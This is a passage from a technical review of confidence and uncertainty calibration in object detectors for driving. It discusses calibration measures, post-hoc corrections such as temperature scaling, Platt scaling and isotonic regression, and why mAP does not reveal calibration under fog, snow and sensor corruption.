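The von Mises distribution has only one peak, which is a problem for cars that look similar from the front and the back. Suppose a detector gets nine out of ten such headings exactly right and the tenth backwards. The best-fitting κ is then about 2.9, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 34°. This is far too large for the nine correct headings and far too small for the tenth, which is off by 180°.

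Zhong and colleagues trained the LiDAR-based detector SECOND with both the usual box losses and likelihood losses. Its AP for moderately difficult cars in KITTI was 78.8%, compared with 78.1% for the ordinary detector. With only the likelihood losses, AP fell to 76.6%. One possible reason is that a network can reduce a likelihood loss by raising the variance of a difficult box, which also weakens the training signal for improving the box. In their tests, a Kalman-type tracker performed better with the predicted variances than with one fixed variance for all detections.

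### Coverage and the miscalibration area

Error margins are calibrated if 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. For a Gaussian prediction, the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the mean, or 0.82 m for σ = 0.5 m. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. If 90% intervals for position have a coverage of only 70%, the margins are too narrow and the detector is overconfident about position.

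If the errors are Gaussian, 70% coverage means that they are 1.59 times as large as the detector predicts. The other intervals then fall short as well:

| Claimed coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 99% | 90% |

The miscalibration area (MCA) averages the gap over all levels of claimed coverage p:

MCA = ∫₀¹ |actual coverage(p) − p| dp.

In the example, the MCA is 14%. If Gaussian errors are k times as large as predicted, the MCA is |(2/π)·arctan(k) − ½|, which is 0 for k = 1 and approaches 50% as k grows. When k is close to 1, each percentage point of MCA means that the margins are about 3% too narrow or too wide. The MCA does not distinguish between the two because it uses the absolute value.

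MCA checks one box value at a time. Beemelmanns and colleagues check the three centre coordinates jointly, using the squared Mahalanobis distance, which here is the sum of e²/σ² over the coordinates. If the variances are right and the errors are independent, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has an average of 3 and 5% of values above 7.8. They report the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. This measure mostly agreed with MCA in their tests.

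Like D-ECE, MCA does not show whether the margins are informative. As a simple baseline, the researchers replaced the predicted variances with a linear function of distance, fitted separately for each class. On clean data, PETR's MCA for centre position was 2.4% with this rule, compared with 4.4% for the uncorrected network output. Yet the rule gives a fully visible car and a half-hidden one the same margin at the same distance.

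### Three early corrections

Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Can We Trust You?*, showed early on that predicted variances could be miscalibrated. They added variance outputs to PIXOR, a LiDAR-based detector that works on a bird's-eye view, and trained it on KITTI cars. For most box values, the predicted intervals were too wide at low confidence levels and too narrow at high ones. As training continued, the forward-position predictions kept getting more accurate, but their calibration error tended to rise after epoch 65.

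They proposed three corrections. Temperature scaling divides every variance for a box value by a constant T, so a T below 1 widens the margins. Isotonic regression replaces each predicted probability with the observed frequency, as it does for scores. A calibration loss penalises the difference between σ² and e² during training. On held-out KITTI data, the average calibration error over the class score and six box values was 15.9% without correction, 11.5% with the calibration loss, 5.9% with temperature scaling and 1.1% with isotonic regression. Combining isotonic regression with the calibration loss reduced it to 0.5%.

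Isotonic regression produces a corrected distribution that is no longer Gaussian, so a standard Kalman filter can't use it directly. Temperature scaling keeps the distribution Gaussian and needs less data. Both methods worked with 1% of the correction data, but isotonic regression became much worse at 0.4%.

Feng and colleagues also applied the KITTI corrections to nuScenes, which has different cities, weather and sensors. The corrections removed nearly half of the average error, which fell from 21.8% to 12.6% with temperature scaling and to 12.0% with isotonic regression. Refitting on just 1% of the nuScenes data reduced it further, to 7.8% and 3.0% respectively.

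They also found that, for cars straight ahead, the errors in forward position and length had a correlation of 0.62, a problem that still affects current detectors. LiDAR measures the near end of such a car well but hardly detects the far end. If the detector makes the car 0.4 m too long at the far end, the centre also moves 0.2 m farther away. Separate variances for position and length can therefore both be calibrated and still misstate the uncertainty in the near bumper's position.

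### Results on clean and corrupted data

Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted their corrections on 40% of the clean nuScenes validation data and tested them on the rest and on MultiCorrupt. Their temperature scaling uses a separate constant for each class and box value, chosen to minimise MCA. The density-aware version also adjusts each variance according to how closely the detection's features resemble those seen in training. The table gives the MCA in per cent on clean and then corrupted data.

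| Detector and box value | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Density-aware scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETR, centre | 4.4 → 5.1 | 1.7 → 3.8 | 1.5 → 3.5 |
| PETR, size | 4.6 → 6.2 | 2.1 → 4.2 | 2.1 → 4.2 |
| PETR, heading | 11.4 → 12.5 | 8.1 → 10.3 | 8.1 → 9.5 |
| LiDAR-based, centre | 4.7 → 6.4 | 1.5 → 5.3 | 1.5 → 4.0 |
| LiDAR-based, size | 4.6 → 6.3 | 1.9 → 5.1 | 1.8 → 3.9 |
| LiDAR-based, heading | 14.6 → 15.6 | 6.0 → 8.4 | 6.0 → 8.1 |

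(The last uncorrected figure is the average of the six individual results. The paper's own summary gives 16.3.)

Temperature scaling loses much of its benefit under corruption. For the LiDAR-based detector, it removed about two thirds of the error in the centre margins on clean data but only a sixth on corrupted data. The scaling constants come from clean data and aren't adjusted when snow changes the errors. An MCA of 5.3% is still moderate. It would result if all margins were about 18% too narrow, or a similar amount too wide.

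Calibration also varied with the type of corruption. With temperature scaling, the LiDAR-based detector's MCA for centre position ranged from 3.5% under motion blur to 7.6% under spatial misalignment, and PETR's ranged from 2.9% in darkness to 4.8% with added brightness. The distance-based rule did worst. Its MCA rose from 2.4% to 7.4% for PETR and from 4.7% to 9.9% for the LiDAR-based detector, because distance gives no information about the state of the sensor.

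Heading has the largest errors in every column, and reversed boxes may be part of the reason. On clean data, training with the energy score instead of the likelihood loss lowered the MCA for centre position from 4.7% to 3.4% for the LiDAR-based detector but raised it from 4.4% to 6.9% for PETR.

Calibration was worse in a new city than under the simulated corruptions. For the PETR trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, the MCA before temperature scaling was 10.1% for centre position and 11.8% for size, about twice the corrupted figures in the table. Temperature scaling lowered the two values to 8.6% and 7.5%. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's expectation that box geometry varies little between cities, although the different training data may explain part of the increase.

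### Dropout and ensembles

Sampling methods estimate uncertainty from how much several predictions disagree. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, switching off random parts of it each time, while an ensemble runs several separately trained networks. If the predicted boxes for a car are close together, its margin is small. Beemelmanns and colleagues used six runs or six networks, and calibration was poor even on clean data. For PETR, the MCA for centre position was 35.9% with dropout and 28.9% with an ensemble. For the LiDAR-based detector, it was 31.6% with dropout and 23.1% with an ensemble. The margins were mostly too narrow. If the errors were Gaussian, an MCA in this range would mean they were two to four times as large as predicted.

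As with the confidence scores, the researchers blame the merging of boxes in crowded scenes. Six runs of a detector produce six lists of boxes, which they grouped by object using DBSCAN, a clustering method that links nearby boxes of the same class. nuScenes has many traffic cones and barriers close together. If two cones are 0.6 m apart and their boxes are merged, the averaged box lies halfway between them. It can match only one cone, so the other counts as missed, and the spread within the group partly reflects the gap between the cones. A stricter distance limit can split up the boxes for a distant car whose depth estimates vary by a metre. For PETR with dropout, none of the limits they tried brought the MCA below 34%, and neither did increasing the number of runs to twelve.

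Crowding may not be the only cause. Six networks that look at the same photographs can all misjudge a car's depth in the same way, and their agreement is then a poor guide to the error. *LiDAR-MIMO* (Pitropov, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports much better results for dropout and ensembles on KITTI, with calibration errors of 5% to 7% for the box values. Beemelmanns and colleagues point out that KITTI has fewer classes and less crowded scenes. But Pitropov and colleagues also used networks that predicted their own variances, and applied temperature scaling afterwards. The two studies therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from crowding.

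Running time is another obstacle. In the same study, a PointPillars detector took 36 ms per frame, compared with 100 ms for four dropout runs and 112 ms for an ensemble of four.

### When the point cloud is rotated

Density-aware scaling improved the LiDAR-based detector's centre margins under five of the six corruptions. In snow, for example, the MCA was 2.2%, compared with 4.5% for plain temperature scaling. Under spatial misalignment, it was 8.9%, worse than both plain scaling (7.6%) and the uncorrected margins (8.2%).

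The way MultiCorrupt creates this corruption helps to explain the result. The MultiCorrupt paper lists it as affecting both sensors, but the published code applies it only to the LiDAR data, moving the point cloud relative to the cameras and leaving the images unchanged. Each severity level affects only part of the data, and on average 60% is undisturbed.

Cars in a rotated cloud still have normal features, so nothing in them would cause a LiDAR-based detector to widen the cars' margins or lower their scores. A 2° rotation shifts a car at a range of 30 m by about 1 m. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.2 m, the true centre is about five standard deviations from the predicted one. Because the density estimate uses the same features, it does not flag these cars as unusual, and the correction probably keeps the margins narrow or narrows them further.

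Even if the density estimate had clearly detected the corruption, it could not have changed the variance enough to account for a box that is off by a metre. For this detector, density can change a variance by at most 15%, which changes the standard deviation by about 7% and the MCA by about two percentage points, roughly the size of the improvement in snow.

The size margins support this explanation. Rotating a car does not change its length, width or height, and density-aware scaling reduced the MCA for size under misalignment from 4.5% to 2.9%.

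### Boxes missing from the average

All these MCA figures cover only matched detections, because a false alarm has no true position to check its margin against. The matching rule also counts a box more than 2 m from a real car as a false alarm, so the average leaves out the largest position errors.

Suppose a detector predicts a standard deviation of 0.3 m for every box, and this is correct for half of them. A fault moves the other half by 1.5 m. Almost none of their intervals contain the true position, so coverage at every level is half what it should be and the MCA is 25%. If the fault moves those boxes by 2.5 m instead, they no longer match any ground-truth box and are excluded from the MCA, which drops to zero and indicates perfect calibration even though half the detector's boxes are further off than before.

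This affects the misalignment results because, at 3°, previously well-centred boxes beyond 38 m no longer match, so the 8.9% figure excludes some of the worst errors. Those boxes count as false alarms and raise D-ECE, so evaluators need to read the two measures together.

The cut-off can also make correct margins look too wide. Suppose a camera-based detector's depth errors for distant cars have a standard deviation of 2 m, and the detector predicts this correctly. Only detections with errors below 2 m count as matches, which is about 68% of them if the other coordinates are exact. The 50% interval contains the truth for 73% of these matches, and the MCA for depth is 16% even though every predicted variance is correct.

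One remedy is to evaluate badly placed boxes as a separate group. Harakeh and Waslander do this for boxes whose IoU with a real object is between 0.1 and 0.5, and Pitropov and colleagues use a similar group in 3D. For PointPillars with dropout, the average energy score was 0.45 for matched boxes and 0.66 for badly placed ones, where lower is better. These scores also depend on the size of the position errors, so calibration alone does not explain the difference.

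Rosèn (2024), in *Uncertainty estimation in multi-modal 3D object detection*, trained a version of the fusion detector BEVFusion to treat all the detections in a frame as one set. The statistical model gives each detection a probability of existing and a Gaussian for its box, and includes a term for objects the detector missed. The loss is computed over several ways of pairing detections with labelled objects. Treating the detections as a set gave more accurate uncertainty estimates than modelling each one separately, but lower detection performance.

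## Why a more accurate detector can be worse calibrated

The opposite of Rosèn's trade-off also happens when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms but gives them less trustworthy scores. Such a detector counts as an improvement on a corruption test set that reports only mAP and NDS.

### What mAP leaves out

The argument that mAP cannot certify calibration has three premises.

1. Average precision uses scores only to sort the detections of one class.
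2. A strictly increasing function, applied to all the scores of a class, leaves their order unchanged.
3. Such a function can turn calibrated scores into badly overconfident or underconfident ones.

Two detectors can therefore have identical mAP and very different calibration errors. Taking the square root of calibrated scores illustrates this:

| Calibrated score (equal to precision) | Square root | Overconfidence |
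|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 9 points |
| 0.49 | 0.70 | 21 points |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 25 points |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 16 points |

Taking the square root ten times lifts all four scores above 0.99, and squaring them instead makes them underconfident. Neither changes the mAP. Even using a different function for each class leaves mAP unchanged, because mAP averages results computed separately for each class. Every pedestrian could score lower than every car without affecting mAP, although those scores would be badly misleading for a planner that compares the two classes.

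The invariance holds for the full list of detections. With a detection threshold of 0.3, taking the square root of each score would keep every box that originally scored 0.09 or more, so both precision and recall could change.

Beemelmanns and colleagues give a real example with SECOND, a LiDAR-based detector. Fitting a separate isotonic regression for each class reduced its D-ECE on clean data from 15.5% to 1.9%, while its listed mAP stayed at 54.5%. However, the team probably did not recompute mAP for each correction, which makes the identical values weaker evidence that accuracy was unchanged. The paper also lists the same mAP, 54.36%, for six density-aware score corrections that should order the boxes differently and for a correction that changes only the box variances. Isotonic regression may change mAP slightly because it can make two scores equal. Kuzucu and colleagues found a small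 effect for Deformable DETR, whose AP fell from 44.1 to 43.7 with one version of isotonic regression and stayed at 44.1 with another.

### When calibration does affect mAP

A correction that gives many detections the same score can lower mAP. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (Gilg, Teepe and colleagues, 2021) corrected the scores of CenterNet, a 2D detector, with histogram binning, which replaces every score in a range with the precision measured for that range. With seven ranges for each of three box sizes, mAP fell from 40.1 to 35.7. Boxes of similar size that had scored 0.72 and 0.84 now had the same score, so the detector could no longer rank one above the other. Interpolating linearly between the ranges and placing the same number of detections in each range recovered most of the loss. Further adjustments raised mAP to 40.4, slightly above the original.

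That last gain has a different cause, which Gilg and colleagues derive from the formula for AP. Let P₁, P₂ and so on be the true match probabilities of the detections, sorted by score, and let G be the number of labelled objects. If the matches are independent, the expected AP is

E[AP] = (1/G) × Σ Pᵢ × (1 + P₁ + … + Pᵢ₋₁)/i.

Suppose an image has two labelled objects and two detections, with match probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The expected AP is (0.9 + 0.5 × 1.9/2)/2 = 0.69 if the more reliable detection is ranked first, and (0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5/2)/2 = 0.59 if it is ranked second. Moving a more probable match ahead of a less probable neighbour always raises the expected AP, so it is highest when the detections are ranked in descending order of true match probability.

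A detector can miss this optimum if the same score corresponds to different accuracy in different groups of boxes. Suppose large boxes scored 0.6 are right 80% of the time and small boxes scored 0.7 are right 50% of the time. The detector ranks the small boxes first, and correcting the scores for each size separately reverses the order. Miscalibration can therefore lower mAP when it differs between groups, but not when all boxes of a class share it. Correcting for box size raised mAP by at most 0.6 points across the detectors that Gilg and colleagues tested, so the effect is modest and a high mAP remains weak evidence of good calibration.

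### Two detectors in fog

Suppose two detectors process the same foggy scenes, which contain 100 labelled objects. For simplicity, each detector gives all its boxes the same score.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes reported | 50 | 70 |
| Score of each box | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Correct boxes | 30 | 49 |
| Precision | 60% | 70% |
| Recall | 30% | 49% |
| AP, with ties in random order | about 0.19 | about 0.35 |
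| D-ECE | 0 | 0.20 |

B is more accurate than A by every measure in the table except the last. But taken literally, B's scores predict 7 false alarms among its 70 boxes, and there are actually 21. A's scores predict 20 false alarms, which matches the actual number.

The Brier score separates the two qualities, because its split for a single detection also works for groups of detections with the same score. If n_b of the n detections have score s_b, and their precision is π_b, then

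Brier score = Σ (n_b/n) × (s_b − π_b)² + Σ (n_b/n) × π_b(1 − π_b).

The first sum measures calibration error. The second, called refinement, is low when each group of detections is either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A's Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and B's is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. B's refinement term is 0.03 lower than A's, but its calibration error is 0.04 higher, so its Brier score is worse. If B's scores were 0.7 instead of 0.9, its Brier score would be 0.21.

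Suppose a third detector, C, reports the same 70 boxes as B but scores the doubtful ones lower. It gives 50 boxes a score of 0.9, of which 45 are correct, and 20 boxes a score of 0.2, of which 4 are correct. Precision and recall over the whole list are the same as B's, but the refinement term drops to 0.11 and AP rises to about 0.44. Taking the square root of C's scores would leave the refinement term and AP unchanged but raise D-ECE from 0 to 0.11.

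Better features in fog can add correct boxes, as in B, or separate good boxes from bad ones, as in C. Both changes raise mAP, and neither requires the scores to match precision. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats refinement and calibration as separate targets when training image classifiers. It measures refinement by how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. On images with altered brightness, its method had better refinement and accuracy than earlier methods, and its calibration error was lower or about the same.

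Ordinary training can also push scores too high without harming accuracy. *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* (2024) explains that a network can become overconfident by overfitting the log loss without making more classification errors. Raising the score of a correct training example from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts its loss from 0.105 to 0.010, so training continues to reward higher scores for examples the network already gets right. If only 90% of similar detections are right on new data, the same change raises their average loss from 0.33 to 0.47, even though the order of the detections may not change.

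### Comparisons between detectors

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested two detectors. On clean nuScenes data, the more accurate one is worse calibrated by one measure and better calibrated by another.

| | SECOND (LiDAR) | PETR (cameras) |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 54.5% | 38.3% |
| D-ECE | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| LaECE | 17.4% | 27.2% |
| D-ECE after isotonic regression for each class | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| LaECE after the same correction | 9.1% | 22.9% |

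After correction, SECOND is better on both measures. Its high D-ECE came mostly from the scale of its scores, which a correction can change.

Kuzucu and colleagues measured 14 detectors on COCO photographs, using the version of LaECE that gives credit for any overlap. The more accurate detectors tended to have lower calibration errors (the correlation between AP and error was about −0.5), but accuracy alone predicted the error poorly. Seven of the detectors had an AP between 42 and 45, and their errors ranged from 12.7% to 34.4%. EVA and Co-DETR, two of the most accurate, both had an AP of 64.5, but EVA's error was 17.4% and Co-DETR's was 10.8%. When measured with LaACE instead, EVA had the lower error, at 21.2% compared with 23.0% for Co-DETR.

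These detectors differ in design, size and training data, any of which could affect the scores. A fairer test changes only how one detector is trained, and the same study allows this for Deformable DETR. Training it with MbLS, which penalizes large differences between logits, improved its detection on COCO (its LRP error fell from 57.3% to 56.8%) but raised its LaECE from 12.7% to 16.5%. Cal-DETR, a version trained with a different calibration method, improved both on COCO, with an LRP error of 56.2% and a LaECE of 11.6%. On Obj45K, a set of photographs from another source, Cal-DETR still detected objects better than the ordinary version (an LRP error of 71.1% against 72.0%), but its LaECE was higher (18.8% against 16.4%). Its LaACE was slightly lower, so whether its calibration was worse again depends on the measure.

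Calibration can also improve while accuracy stays the same. Popordanoska and colleagues found that a few more rounds of training with a calibration penalty reduced Faster R-CNN's calibration error without lowering its AP.

### Five detectors in real bad weather

Mahin and colleagues compared accuracy and calibration on real photographs of bad weather. They trained five 2D detectors on 12,424 clear-day images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset. They tested them on clear-day images from the same dataset and on fog, rain, snow and night images from another dataset, ACDC. A match required an IoU of 0.5. Their expected calibration error (ECE) compares scores with precision, as D-ECE does.

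| Detector | mAP, clear | mAP, mean of bad conditions | Share kept | ECE, clear | ECE, bad conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2% | 43.7% | 73% | 1.6% | 1.3–1.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0% | 50.1% | 75% | 2.0% | 1.3–1.7% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2% | 50.9% | 75% | 2.1% | 1.4–1.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9% | 45.0% | 80% | 20.2% | 23.7–28.4% |
| DETR | 28.0% | 19.2% | 69% | 43.8% | 53.1–57.9% |

Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its accuracy, yet its calibration error was more than ten times that of the YOLO models. YOLOv8n lost 57.5% of its mAP at night, but its ECE fell from 1.6% to 1.4%. Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO models' scores stay reliable in bad weather. Two features of the measurements weaken this conclusion.

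mAP and ECE weight the classes differently. mAP averages four classes equally, so buses and trucks determine half of it. The night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars and 829 people. YOLOv8n lost 88% of its AP for buses and 85% for trucks, but only 28% for cars. ECE pools all detections, so it mainly reflects cars and people, and a large drop in the scores for buses would hardly affect it.

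The other is the number of low-scored boxes, which can dilute D-ECE. Mahin and colleagues state neither a minimum score nor the number of bins. AP cannot normally exceed the recall of the list of boxes it is computed from, but for cars on clear days, YOLOv8n has an AP of 77.6% and a reported recall of only 70.4%. Its AP therefore seems to come from a longer list than its recall does, one that includes boxes with lower scores. Faster R-CNN's AP of 75.6% and recall of 80.6% for cars could both come from one list.

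A rough calculation shows that dilution could be large enough to produce the published ECE of 1.4%. The reported precision and recall imply that YOLOv8n produced about 2,000 boxes at night, 62% of them correct, compared with about 80% on clear days. If the scores of these 2,000 boxes were 20 points too high, and the ECE also covered about 27,000 boxes with scores near zero, nearly all of them false, the ECE would be 1.4%. The 27,000 boxes amount to 55 extra per image, which is realistic because the usual evaluation software for YOLO models keeps boxes with scores down to 0.001 by default.

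DETR's ECE of 57.9% must come from a very different list of boxes. If its scores are too high, each box can add at most its own score to the error, so the average score must be at least 0.58. The comparison with the YOLO models may therefore be between a short list of confident boxes and a long list of mostly doubtful ones. The YOLO models could still be well calibrated at every score. A reliability diagram, or a second ECE calculation with a minimum score of 0.3, would show whether they are.

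Comparing one detector across conditions avoids some of these problems, and Faster R-CNN in fog is the clearest case. Its mAP was higher in fog than on clear days (60.0% against 55.9%), but so was its ECE (24.4% against 20.2%). For cars, AP hardly changed (75.6% and 76.0%), but precision fell from 48% to 35%. The extra false boxes probably ranked below most of the correct ones, where they have little effect on AP, but they can still raise the calibration error if their scores are well above zero. The fog images come from another dataset and include only 23 buses, so fog may not be the cause, but the result shows that mAP and calibration error can rise together.

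### Calibration before and after a robustness method

The most direct evidence comes from measuring the same detector before and after a change meant to make it more robust. A few studies have done this for 2D detectors, with mixed results.

Danish, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection*, trained detectors on images from one set of conditions and tested them on others. To make the detectors more robust, they first used augmentation, passing each training image through the network together with a copy altered by random blur, noise, colour changes or similar damage. They left out simulated weather to keep the comparison with other methods fair. Augmentation alone improved detection in the new conditions but worsened calibration, increasing D-ECE in both the new and the original conditions.

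The researchers then added an alignment step, which penalises differences in class probabilities and, separately, in boxes between the clean image and its damaged copy. With alignment, both accuracy and calibration improved. If the two sets of detections were identical, the same boxes would be correct in both images, and good calibration on clean images would carry over to the damaged ones. Matching only the scores would not be enough, because blur can also shift a box so far that it is no longer correct. The alignment step also does not test whether the clean scores were right.

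Domain adaptation, which trains a detector further on unlabelled images from the new conditions, has given more favourable results. In *Domain Adaptive Object Detection via Balancing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning*, Munir, Khan and colleagues (2023) adapted the 2D detector FCOS from clear street scenes to simulated fog. They ran the detector ten times on each unlabelled image with Monte Carlo dropout. They then trained it on boxes with a high average score and little variation across the runs, treating these "pseudo-labels" as real labels. They cropped the image around less certain boxes and used the crops to train the network to produce similar features for clear and foggy images.

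mAP in fog rose from 20.4% to 39.8%, close to the 41.5% of a detector trained with real labels for the foggy images. Munir and colleagues also measured calibration error after each round of adaptation and found that it fell. Pseudo-labels and aligned features each reduced the error, and combining them reduced it most. An earlier version of the work, *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021), found that a detector trained in the original conditions was poorly calibrated in the new ones, while one trained in the new conditions was much better calibrated there. Adaptation may therefore improve calibration simply by making the new conditions more familiar to the detector.

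This benefit isn't guaranteed. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that calibration can get worse even if adaptation aligns the features. Poor calibration can also reduce accuracy, because many adaptation methods choose pseudo-labels by score. If a method keeps boxes scored above 0.8 and only half of them are right in fog, half the pseudo-labels are wrong, and the detector learns to repeat its false alarms. If real objects score too low, the method leaves them out. Munir and colleagues use agreement between repeated runs to reduce this problem, but in a test that adapted a detector from computer-generated images to real streets, 12.5% of the pseudo-labels were still wrong in the second round of their best version.

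Research on classifiers gives some further support for robust training. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compared several ways of training traffic-sign classifiers for snow and rain. It reports that training on images altered by a learned model of the weather can improve both accuracy and calibration, though a classifier, unlike a detector, cannot miss an object.

No published study appears to compare calibration error before and after applying a robustness method to 3D detectors that combine cameras and LiDAR. Recent work reports only accuracy. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) modified three fusion detectors so that each keeps a separate path for camera features that does not depend on LiDAR. They trained the detectors with one sensor missing in half of the examples. Without LiDAR, the original detectors scored zero mAP and the modified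 versions scored 32.8% to 34.7%. The modified versions also did better on clean data and in all 25 simulated weather settings, where they gained 1 to 7 points of mAP.

These gains do not establish how the confidence scores change. When LiDAR fails, the modified detectors rely on depth estimates from images, so they may place more boxes too far from the true centres. Their scores should fall to reflect this, but training with missing sensors does not ensure that they fall by the right amount. The method includes a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the detector relies on image features guided by LiDAR. Its average drops from 0.81 on clean data to 0.49 when LiDAR is lost. Zhang and colleagues state that this number is not a calibrated estimate of LiDAR reliability, because training adjusts it only to improve detection.

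A before-and-after comparison would also need care when the original detector reports no boxes, because D-ECE is undefined without detections. Comparing only scenes where both versions report boxes would help.

### The objection from recalibration

A correction to SECOND's scores removed most of its D-ECE without retraining, which suggests that a team could choose the detector with the highest mAP and correct its scores afterwards. In the fog example, the correction would lower detector B's scores from 0.9 to 0.7, making B as well calibrated as A and still more accurate.

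The advice is sound if the team has labelled data from the conditions in which the detector will operate. But precision at a given score changes with the conditions. Suppose B's boxes scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time on clear days and 70% of the time in fog. A correction fitted to clear days leaves the score at 0.9, so B remains overconfident by 20 points in fog. A correction fitted to fog makes B underconfident by 20 points on clear days. A compromise of 0.8 is wrong by 10 points in both. No function of the score alone can be right in both conditions, because it maps 0.9 to a single number. The same problem appears in SECOND, whose D-ECE after a correction fitted to clean data was 1.9% on clean data and 7.1% under corruption.

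A correction could use a different function for each kind of weather, but someone would still have to measure the detector's precision in each. Unlabelled images of fog are enough to calculate its average score in fog, but not to count how many of its boxes are correct. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for classifiers adapted to new conditions. Even after adaptation, they are usually more accurate in the original conditions, so labels from those conditions make their scores look better justified than they are. *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* proposes estimating accuracy in the new conditions without labels, and reports that earlier methods for this problem do not work.

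Images with simulated corruption need no new labels, but the quality of a correction fitted to them depends on how realistic the simulation is. Simulated snow usually doesn't cover the cars, so such a correction could lower the scores of real snow-covered cars that the detector had identified correctly.

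## Correcting scores when conditions change

Post-hoc recalibration leaves the detector unchanged and passes its scores through a small function fitted on held-out labelled data. How well this works depends on whether the function can represent the error in the scores and whether the labelled data resemble the conditions in which the detector will run.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

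In an earlier example, corruption lowered the share of correct detections from 60% to 40% without changing the distribution of scores among either correct or false detections. Detections with a score of 0.8, calibrated on clean data, then had a precision of only 0.64. Suppose a team has labelled data from the corrupted conditions and wants to correct that score.

Temperature scaling divides the logit by a constant:

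s′ = σ(ℓ/T).

A score of 0.8 has a logit of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Dividing the logit by T = 2.41 gives 0.58, which corresponds to a score of 0.64. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it.

Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one constant and adds another:

s′ = σ(aℓ + b).

With a = 1 and b = −0.81, the logit of 1.39 again becomes 0.58 and the score becomes 0.64. For both methods, the team usually picks the constants that minimise log loss on the held-out detections.

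Isotonic regression finds the function g that minimises Σ (g(s) − y)², where s is a detection's score and y is 1 for a match and 0 for a false alarm. It assumes no fixed formula for g and requires only that g never falls as s rises. Suppose 65 of 100 held-out detections scored 0.79 are matches, but only 63 of 100 scored 0.80. Because g cannot follow this drop in precision, the procedure pools the two groups and gives both a score of 128/200 = 0.64.

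All three methods turn 0.8 into 0.64, but temperature and Platt scaling treat the other scores quite differently.

| Original score | Precision under corruption | Temperature, T = 2.41 | Platt, a = 1, b = −0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

Platt scaling is exact here because the change in the share of correct detections multiplies the odds at every score by 0.44. This adds ln 0.44 = −0.81 to every log-odds, which is the offset b. Temperature scaling has no offset, so it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and raises the score of 0.20, which was already too high. *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2022), a study of several such corrections, found this kind of error in a real detector. Mask R-CNN was overconfident about pedestrians in street scenes at every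 level of confidence. A single temperature cannot correct this because it cannot lower scores on both sides of 0.5.

The offset can also correct underconfidence that temperature scaling cannot. In the earlier darkness example, a drop of 1.5 in every logit turned a score of 0.80 into 0.47. Adding 1.5 restores the score, but no temperature can raise 0.47 above 0.5. Temperature scaling works well when training has made all logits too extreme by the same factor. Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve, so it can also correct a detector that is overconfident only above a certain score, such as 0.7.

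None of the three can separate a cluster of snowflakes scored 0.9 from a real car scored 0.9, because both receive the same corrected score.

### Fitting a correction to a detector

Detectors need more care than classifiers because most of the boxes they output have low scores. To keep these boxes from dominating the fit, Kuzucu and colleagues choose a minimum score for each class and fit the correction only to detections above it. They then choose a second threshold for the corrected scores. They also compared temperature scaling with Platt scaling, which adds an offset. With the same data and thresholds, and a separate fit for each class, Platt scaling reduced LaECE from 12.7% to 9.6% on Cityscapes and from 10.6% to 9.6% on COCO.

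Classes differ in their share of false detections, so they need different offsets. On clean nuScenes data, Beemelmanns and colleagues reduced the D-ECE of SECOND, their LiDAR-based detector, from 15.5% to 10.1% with one Platt function for all ten classes. Fitting one function per class reduced it to 2.3%, while fitting one temperature per class reduced it only to 7.8%.

More flexible correction functions need more data to fit. At a detection threshold of 0.30, correcting each of SECOND's ten classes separately took 10 parameters in total with temperature scaling, 20 with Platt scaling and 1,364 with isotonic regression. A rare class may have too few held-out detections to fit its isotonic curve reliably.

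The effect of a correction also depends on the definition of correctness used to fit it. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to matches on COCO, D-ECE fell from 12.8% to 0.9%, but LaECE rose from 13.2% to 16.3%. When they fitted it to overlap instead, LaECE fell to 11.5%, but D-ECE fell only to 11.0%.

### Building calibration into training

Training-time methods change the network's weights instead of correcting its output afterward. Their main attraction was that they need no held-out data to fit a correction, and their developers hoped the calibration benefit would carry over to new conditions. Three of these methods come from overlapping teams working on 2D detectors.

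*Towards Improving Calibration in Object Detection Under Domain Shift* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2022) introduced TCD, a training penalty with two equally weighted parts. The first compares the average score for each class in a training batch with how often that class occurs. The second is the average absolute difference between IoU and score over the boxes assigned to real objects. With TCD, the D-ECE of the 2D detector FCOS fell from 15.1% to 9.4% on clear street scenes and from 18.4% to 5.5% in simulated fog. Temperature scaling, tested for comparison, raised it to 25.3% on clear scenes and 22.7% in fog.

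BPC, which Munir, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Precision and Confidence*, proposed, sorts the detections in each batch into four groups by whether they are correct and whether they score above a cut-off. Its penalty is

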